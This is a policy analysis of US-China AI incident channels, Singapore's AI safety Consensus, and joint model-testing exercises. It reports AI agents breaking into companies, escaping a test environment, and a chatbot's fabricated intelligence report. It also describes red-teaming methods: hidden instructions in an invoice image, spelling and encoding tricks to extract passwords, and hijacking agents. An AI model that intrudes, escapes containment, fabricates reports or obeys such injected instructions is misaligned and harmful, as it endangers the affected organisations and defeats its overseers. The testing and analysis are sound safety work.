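| OpenAI | Broke into OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face, in a technical timeline |
| OpenAI | Hijacked a German website | Reuters |
| OpenAI | Entered closed parts of an Australian government statistics service | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Compromised three organisations | Anthropic |
| Google | Hacked three companies | The Wall Street Journal |
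| Moonshot | Escaped an isolated test environment | Wired |

The Australian case dates from June. OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached the records of individual patients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The public learned of these incidents from developers, victims and journalists. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also published a report on agents that misbehaved during its own cyber tests. Officials elsewhere may have received private warnings, but none of these accounts describes one government alerting another.

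Publication served some of the purpose of a neutral venue. Anyone in Beijing who wanted to know how the agents got into Hugging Face could read the company's timeline, without a phone call or a meeting in Singapore. But publication is unreliable. The German break-in stayed secret until Reuters reported it in September, and a developer with a more embarrassing incident would have more reason to keep quiet.

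### A false report about a Chinese ship

The incident that came closest to a military crisis began with a chatbot's fabricated report. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, retells a CNN report of 18 September. During the conflict between the United States and Iran, intelligence analysts at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the report and realised it was baseless, and the military called off the operation.

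The Pentagon would not comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they did not know about the matter. Huxiu's article dates the episode to spring 2026, but the summary attached to it gives September 2025, so the details may be unreliable.

If the story is right, one person prevented a confrontation by checking a colleague's work, without the help of a hotline or foreign host. If the troops had boarded the ship, Washington would have had to explain to Beijing why it had seized a civilian vessel based on a chatbot's output, and that would have been a proper test of the crisis argument.

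The Huxiu article suggests that the scare led to the US-China incident channel, though it concedes that neither government has linked the two. CNN published its story on 18 September, the two governments met on 20 September, and they announced the channel on 26 September. But according to Asia Times, Reuters had reported on 21 July that an AI dialogue was planned, so the CNN story can't explain why the governments were meeting. The story might have made an incident channel more attractive, or officials might have known about the ship long before CNN did.

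### From Beijing to New York

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold a dialogue on AI but left the format open. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of comments by specialists in US-China technology relations, calls the promise of the new channels "uncertain".

Four months later, on 20 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and trade representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York. They talked for eight hours, according to Huxiu. The meeting was the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations and included their first AI dialogue, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Much of the agenda was about trade, and the negotiators discussed tariff cuts and new councils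 for trade and investment. Greer said controls on chip exports to China were not on the agenda.

The US and China probably made little progress on AI. Someone involved on the Chinese side said that time had been very tight and that the two countries would take up specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported the remarks in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

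After the meeting, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. But the next day he told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline, according to Phoenix Television's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). China may have accepted the idea in principle without discussing how it would work.

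Putting AI under the trade talks was practical because Bessent and He already met regularly and could speak for their leaders, so the two governments didn't have to build a new forum. But a tariff dispute could also interrupt the AI talks. At the Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months, Wu reports.

### What the two governments announced in Washington

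Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. The three-sentence entry announces a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a further exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The White House published a text that differs slightly from the Chinese one. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

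| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the new channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't use it. The two governments will probably find it harder to agree on what counts as an incident if they publish different names for the technology, though the difference is unlikely to make anyone misunderstand an emergency call.

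The Chinese list also includes a separate plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If American forces boarded a Chinese ship because of a faulty AI report, officers would probably need the military line first. The AI channel seems meant for accidents with models.

Two days after the announcement, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI globally. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China wanted the UN to be the main channel and would keep talking to the United States through the dialogue "and other channels". Beijing therefore had no objection in principle to discussing AI elsewhere, though Guo named no other place.

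### Shenzhen and the military pledge

By late October the US and China were discussing whether to make AI cooperation one of the results of their leaders' next meeting, according to sources cited in The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington wanted. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology. He also hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China had not published an equally detailed agenda.

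Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xinhua reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations as a whole. Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI's security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The most concrete result came out the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at length. The pledge appears to go further than the one Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

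Bessent's two statements differ on how much further to go. He first said that people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing a single target. He then said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", which might allow the drone to act alone but not a missile strike on a port. He did not say what counts as human involvement. People were involved at every stage of the cargo ship case and still nearly acted on a false report.

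The agreement, as Bessent described it, is about how each military uses AI. It would not have applied to the summer's incidents, in which companies lost control of models during tests.

### Whether the November dialogue took place

It is unclear whether the US-China AI dialogue due in November ever met as a separate session, and neither government is known to have announced one. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when it would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. By 17 November the governments had not given a date. A week later, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as due that month.

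Officials may have met without publicity, missed the date, or counted the Shenzhen summit as the exchange. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would discuss AI risks at the summit, and in November that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. If the summit did count, its discussion of military AI may have been all that Washington and Beijing intended. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami in mid-December.

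An expert meeting in Singapore has more to contribute if leaders cover AI in part of a summit and no specialists meet afterwards, because the technical questions remain open. If specialists met quietly in November, they may already have begun to settle those questions.

### Looking for Singapore's part

The most direct evidence of influence would be people who took part in both processes. Bessent, Greer and He, whom the governments named as leading the talks, do not appear among the contributors to either Singapore Consensus, and neither do any other US federal officials. But the governments have not published full lists of their delegations, so an adviser who had been to Singapore could have attended the talks in New York.

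Shared wording is just as hard to find. The September announcement is so short and plain that its wording could have come from almost anywhere. Its incident channel resembles a recommendation in the 2026 Consensus, which came out two months earlier and listed shared incident reporting as an area of mutual interest. But Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963, so American officials could have thought of the channel without the Consensus. The language about human control also has an older source, since Biden and Xi used it five months before Singapore's first exchange.

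Participants in unofficial talks were at least close to the official process. Yuyuan Tantian interviewed leading members of US-China Track 2 dialogues, as well as a former OpenAI engineer and California state senator Jerry McNerney. It suggested topics for November but did not claim that any of these people had advised the negotiators. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a discussion at Brookings on what the official talks could do. Chinese officials could therefore read about American experts' suggestions in a state newspaper, but only after the two leaders had agreed on the dialogue and channel.

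The AI channel has a slightly stronger link to a different set of unofficial talks, the US-China Track II Economic Dialogue. Charlene Barshefsky led the American delegation to its thirtieth round in April 2026, according to the Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance's *2026 U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue Convened in Shanghai* (2026). She also chairs the National Committee on US-China Relations, where Bessent gave his November speech, so the official in charge of the AI talks evidently has contact with the people who run this dialogue. That does not show that the dialogue, which covers economics and trade, contributed to the AI channel. If it did, the credit would go to a meeting held in Shanghai without a third country's help.

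Influence of this kind is meant to be hard to see. Participants speak on condition that nobody quotes them, then brief their ministries in private. An official who adopts an idea has good reason to present it as the government's own, especially if it came from a meeting with foreigners. If several groups recommended the same thing, even the official might not know whose advice mattered. Evidence sometimes turns up decades later, as it did for the Pugwash meetings once historians could study Soviet decisions.

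Finding no public trace of unofficial talks is only weak evidence that they didn't help to produce the incident channel, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer starts with a 40% belief that the talks helped, and thinks that if they did, there was a 20% chance of some public trace within a few months. If a careful search then finds no trace, the observer should lower the 40% only to about 35%. Concluding either that Singapore did nothing or that it quietly helped would require better evidence.

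### What the incident channel leaves open

Under Bessent's idea, either government could quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. The published statements do not define a serious incident. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

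The break-in at Hugging Face shows why the definition matters. American models attacked American companies, so if the test is whether an incident threatens national security, Washington could reasonably have decided it had nothing to tell Beijing. If the test is whether a developer lost control of a model, Washington would have had to report the break-in, and Beijing would have had to report the escape of Kimi K3 even if no foreigner was harmed. Chinese developers also distribute models through Hugging Face, so Beijing might have considered the break-in its concern under either test.

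A very broad definition would instead produce too many alerts. CLTR, a British organisation, recorded 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July 2026 alone, according to Huxiu. If all of them had gone through the channel, officials would have handled about ten alerts a day and might have overlooked a serious one.

Open-weight models make it harder to say which government should warn others about an incident. Suppose a German company downloads a Chinese model and runs it as an agent, and the agent breaks into an American hospital's computers. The Chinese developer has no access to the German company's systems and may not know that anything has happened. Under Bessent's phrase about a government's own models, it is unclear whether Beijing should send the warning.

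Huxiu reports that China and the United States have not settled who decides whether a threat is serious, and that China insists on equal treatment so that Washington cannot define the term alone. Yuyuan Tantian wants them to specify which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what happens if a government fails to report one. The last item will be difficult because a government that expects a penalty for reporting late might not report at all.

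The governments also haven't said who would answer the call. Bessent and He are senior enough to reach their presidents, but neither the US Treasury nor a vice-premier responsible for trade has staff monitoring AI models overnight. The two governments would need duty officers who can tell a runaway agent from an ordinary hacker, and engineers to help when the officers can't. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan, also cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could prevent even that.

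The proposed system's largest omission is companies. Manoj Harjani, the Singapore-based researcher, told Lim and Kok that it lacked private-sector involvement. In every case in the table above, the developer or the victim was likely to know more than any government. For an alert to reach a threatened company in China, an American developer would have to notice the problem, decide to tell Washington, and persuade officials that it was serious. Those officials would then have to contact Beijing, where someone would have to find the right company. An agent that copies itself from one network to another could do considerable damage in that time. The engineers who met in Singapore could speed this up by phoning each other, but only if their employers and governments had agreed beforehand to let them. The reporting pilot that Wong proposed would at least collect information from businesses that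 use AI.

In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri argues that a notification channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's interest in comparing pre-release tests fits that proposal.

### The record of earlier hotlines

Washington and Beijing agreed in 1998 to set up a direct line between their presidents, but after the Belgrade embassy bombing in May 1999, Bill Clinton could not speak to Jiang Zemin for a week. The two countries agreed on a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, but China did not take the American call during the 2023 balloon incident. In both cases, the obstacle was China's unwillingness to talk rather than the equipment.

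An AI alert might work better than the call after the Belgrade bombing because the recipient has to do less. Taking that call would have meant listening to an apology before China's leaders had decided how to respond. A message that a model has escaped, with the addresses it is attacking from, is useful even to someone who refuses to reply. Washington and Moscow set up a similar arrangement in 1988, when they opened centres staffed around the clock to send each other notices in fixed formats, for example before missile tests.

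But the sender also has to be willing to call. A government whose company had just lost control of a model would be admitting a failure to its main rival, perhaps before its own public knew, and might reveal what the model can do. This line could therefore fail because the side at fault never calls, unlike the earlier lines, which failed because the injured side would not answer.

### Why 2026 is a weak test

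Trump and Xi bypassed Singapore in a year when they were on good terms. Trump was "remarkably warm" to Xi in Washington, Wu reports, and the two men met three times between May and November. They could raise an AI incident in person or through Bessent and He. Supporters of neutral venues never claimed that governments would use one in those circumstances. Both supporters and sceptics of Singapore's value in a crisis would have predicted the bypass, so it does little to settle their disagreement.

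The incidents also lacked the features that make a crisis dangerous. Nobody accused the American or Chinese government of ordering the attacks. The known victims included American companies, a German website and an Australian government service, but no Chinese ministry or American military base. After the Hugging Face break-in, outsiders could soon see that the models belonged to OpenAI, so a mediator had little to clear up.

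The New York talks and the Shenzhen summit both went ahead despite some strain in relations. Less than two weeks before the talks, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying US models, and three days before the summit, Washington tightened its chip controls. After Shenzhen, Bessent was still warning about "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. The direct channel can evidently withstand some friction, but it has not yet faced anything like the Belgrade bombing or the suspension of official contacts that followed Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

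A better test would be an incident that one government at first believed was deliberate, at a time when the trade talks had stopped. For instance, an American AI agent might shut down part of a Chinese port while Beijing was refusing Bessent's calls. Supporters would have a real example if Chinese engineers used contacts or definitions from Singapore to work out what had happened, and sceptics would have one if the engineers waited for the leaders to start talking again or got their answers from a company's blog.

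## Whether agreed research priorities change what is funded, tested or built

No funder, government or AI company appears to have said publicly that it changed its plans because of either Singapore Consensus. Singapore has had a more visible effect through its testing software and the tests it runs with other governments, but that work began before the first exchange.

### From agreement to adoption

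A list of priorities makes AI safer only if other people act on it. For example, participants in Singapore agree that it is important to find a way to remove dangerous knowledge from an open-weight model so that nobody can easily train it back in. A funder then has to pay for the work, researchers have to find a method that works, and a developer has to use it before releasing a model. If any of these steps fails, the agreement may still build trust between the participants, but it won't make the model safer.

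Citations are poor evidence that a step has succeeded. A funder may cite the Consensus in a call for proposals it had already planned, or borrow a topic from it without citing it. A better test is what the funder would have done without the Consensus. In an essay summarised by UK AISI, France's AI evaluation institute similarly advises testers to decide first which decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step.

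*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* built partly on companies' existing research agendas, which makes its influence hard to trace. A company that now works on a listed topic may be following a plan it already had.

### Who pays for the research

Singapore organised the second exchange to encourage public and private investment in safety research, according to Bengio and colleagues. Singapore itself was the most likely funder to respond. In January 2026 it announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research between 2025 and 2030. MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) lists responsible AI and resource-efficient AI among the priority areas for new research centres, but does not mention the Consensus.

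The minister did mention it that evening, while describing a meeting with Yoshua Bengio in Davos. Teo (2026), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*, said the government was still assessing whether to hold a second exchange and "what would make it useful". The government had hosted the first exchange nine months earlier and may not have been sure what that exchange had achieved.

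Singapore was also funding safety research before the Consensus existed. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, published the grant call *AI RESEARCH-GOVERNANCE* (2025) on 15 April 2025, eleven days before the first exchange. The call offered up to S$1.2 million per project for up to three years, and alignment and safety was one of its three themes.

Funders elsewhere have chosen similar subjects without crediting Singapore. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a research agenda from the American philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, covers how to test a model that can tell it is being tested and how weaker supervisors can oversee stronger systems. Both questions are also in the Consensus, which the agenda never mentions. The two documents cite several of the same papers, which could explain the overlap. Schmidt Sciences' funding call also excludes some of the work the Consensus recommends,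 such as watermarks for AI-generated content. The Consensus doesn't rank its subjects, so it gives little help to a funder that has to choose among them on a limited budget.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research on risks from many interacting AI agents has a similar timing problem. According to *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, applications closed on 8 August 2026, only weeks after the second Consensus came out, so the organisers had almost certainly chosen the subject by the time it was published.

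Britain's Alignment Project links its research agenda to funding much more directly, because the same programme chooses the subject and pays for the work. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million, and the total had reached £27 million when UK AISI announced the first 60 grants. Its backers include Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Singapore could do something similar by reserving part of its research budget for problems in the Consensus and inviting joint proposals from researchers in different countries.

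### What researchers study

Most published safety research predates the Consensus, so it provides a baseline for measuring later change. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which examines how far the field addresses harm to Black people, counts 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025. About 35% concern interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Another 19% concern red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and 18% concern training models to behave as intended. Almost none of the papers address catastrophic risks, and 94% rely on automated measurements.

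The 2026 Consensus calls for some very different work, including real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health and studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker. If funders follow it, such studies should make up a larger share of papers by about 2028. A three-year grant from the Singapore call could still be running then, so the lack of a visible change in 2026 is weak evidence about whether funders are following it.

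### Testing models together

The international network of government testers has run three joint exercises, and Singapore helped lead all of them. According to Korea AISI, the United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan led the work when it began in November 2024. The United States is not listed among the participants in the second and third exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | United States |
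|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge in several languages | Co-leader |
| June 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages, and cybersecurity | Not listed |
| July 2025 | Four unnamed models, plus two as judges | AI agents: fraud, data leaks and cyberattacks | Not listed |

In the first exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes found that small differences in method, such as two teams using different versions of the same test, could change the results a great deal. For the second, members wrote 6,000 translated prompts and ran more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

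The third exercise dealt with AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and data leaks and Britain the work on cyberattacks. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), a web page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also counts Japan as a leader.

Singapore tested two models on tasks in English and eight other languages. Some requests were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap. For example, an agent might have to post messages from a file when one of them included a password, or read a web page with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger.

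The larger model, whose weights are closed, passed 46% of the tasks on average, with scores ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller, open model averaged 23%. Not all failures were dangerous, because on some innocent tasks an agent also failed if it refused to help or couldn't operate the tools. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks went wrong because the agent could not carry them out. The testers ran each combination of model and language only once.

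Two more models acted as judges. They disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and language, and were usually more lenient. The judges classed one request, for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, as harmless. The human markers could see the judges' verdicts, so they might have disagreed more often if they had marked independently.

The British-led testers gave two open models 119 hacking exercises and changed one setting at a time, such as the number of attempts or the tools available. They used CAISI's published version of one test, so the other governments benefited from American code without needing American officials to take part.

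Seah and colleagues write that they cared more about learning how to test agents than about the scores. Some of what the members learned is now in NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the guide the network completed for outside testers. It tells testers to check automated judges against human markers on a sample of answers, refers them to an IMDA handbook for advice on choosing measures and repeating tests, and recommends Singapore's Moonshot software alongside Britain's Inspect.

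This is better evidence of influence than any available for the Consensus, because a tester who follows the guide will use Singapore's tools in a specific way. But the evidence is limited because Singapore belongs to the network and may have suggested the references itself, and because the guide draws most heavily on an American document. None of this required the exchange, since the joint tests were under way five months before it first met.

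Singapore also works with single partners, such as South Korea. Their joint tests checked whether AI agents leaked data during 12 realistic office and customer service tasks, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026). The agents sometimes completed a task correctly but still mishandled the data, so a company that checks only the finished work could miss a leak.

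### The 2026 red-teaming challenge

Unlike the network, Singapore's red-teaming challenge includes China. In November 2024, IMDA brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries for the first challenge, to look for biased stereotypes (IMDA, 2025). The second, from 19 to 21 January 2026, drew more than 80 people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries. Concordia AI nominated the Chinese team, and there was no American team.

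Participants had three hours to make simulated AI applications give up hidden passwords or take forbidden actions. They faced seven problems in English and the same seven in a language from their region. In one application, an invoice contained instructions that became readable only when the software shrank the image. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Way of attacking | English | Regional languages |
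|---|---|---|
| Using wording whose purpose the application fails to recognise | 48% | 59% |
| Changing spelling or encoding, such as "p@ssW0Rd" | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to authority, politeness or custom | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as a task that overrides the rules | 46% | 47% |

Changes in spelling and encoding made by far the largest difference. A Cambodian participant also got a password by asking in Khmer, as a language learner, for "the word that solves this level". An English request for hints had failed, but it was worded differently, so language may not have been the only reason. An IMDA official told GovInsider that safeguards that look robust in English "can quietly fail" when users switch languages.

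The averages are only a rough comparison of languages. Participants chose their own attacks, and someone who had solved a problem in one language could reuse the idea in the other. IMDA also assigned one of two models to each country, so a difference between Thai and Korean, for example, could come from the model. Both models are fairly small, with 27 billion parameters each, so the results may not apply to the most capable models.

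American government testers have worked on a much larger scale. CAISI, UK AISI and several leading developers analysed a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against each model. Singapore's challenge adds languages such as Lao and Burmese, and testers from China.

The challenge could easily continue without the US government, but it would be harder to run without American companies. Its two models were Google's Gemma and AI Singapore's adaptation of Gemma. If American developers stopped publishing model weights, Singapore would have to rely more on Chinese or European models and might learn less about the systems most of its companies use.

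### When the missing step is adoption

The Consensus itself provides the strongest evidence against the value of agreeing on research priorities. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. In child safety, they consider the science relatively mature and say the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can remove. For techniques that identify AI-generated content, they think the largest barrier is getting developers to agree on standards and build them into applications.

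Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have ten safeguards that work and a typical company uses three of them. At that rate, an eleventh safeguard would add an average of only 0.3 per company. Persuading companies to use six of the existing ten would add three, ten times as many. A regulator, an insurer or a large customer could do that, but a scientific meeting has no power to do so.

The Consensus is most useful for problems that have no working solution yet, though funders may already know about them. If researchers have no reliable way to remove dangerous knowledge from an open-weight model, even a strict law cannot make developers use one. The same is true of confirming that one AI system is fit to supervise another.

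The Consensus can also help separate the two kinds of problem. A developer might tell a regulator that it needs several more years of research before it can keep child abuse material out of its training data. The regulator could cite the Consensus, in which experts from many countries, including people who work for rival developers, consider shared filters ready to use and judge that more research is not the main need.

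### What to compare it with

The closest comparison is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also leads. It is the second edition of a series that governments started after the Bletchley summit. According to its abstract, more than 100 experts guided the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including the OECD, the EU and the UN, nominated members of its advisory panel. Its list of contributors shows that China was one of those countries. Like the Consensus, the report endorses no particular policy.

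Bengio and colleagues describe the Consensus as a complement to the International AI Safety Report, which sets out what researchers know about AI's capabilities and risks. The Consensus recommends what to study next. An official in Beijing or Washington can learn from either document whether foreign scientists take loss of control seriously. The Consensus should therefore get credit only for what it adds to the Report, such as its research priorities and the contacts people make at the meeting.

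A funder could cheaply test whether the Singapore Consensus affects how grant managers would divide money among safety topics. Before the next Consensus comes out, the funder could ask 40 grant managers to divide an imaginary £10 million. It would then give all of them the International AI Safety Report, give a random half the new Consensus as well, and ask them to divide the money again. If the two groups gave similar answers, the Consensus would probably have little effect on funding. A difference would show that it can change grant managers' priorities, but the funder would still need to check whether actual budgets changed.

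Singapore would find it harder to show that its exchange adds something to direct contact between companies. Two engineers with authority over their own products can share a working safeguard without waiting for a funder or a new discovery. Leading American developers already have ways to do this, including the Frontier Model Forum, and Alibaba wrote its agent framework with Cisco and Okta without any known help from Singapore. The exchange can add the most when two companies would not otherwise talk, as may be true of Anthropic and ByteDance. To show that the exchange had made a difference, one of them would have to say what it changed after the meeting, such as how it filters training data or confines an agent during tests.
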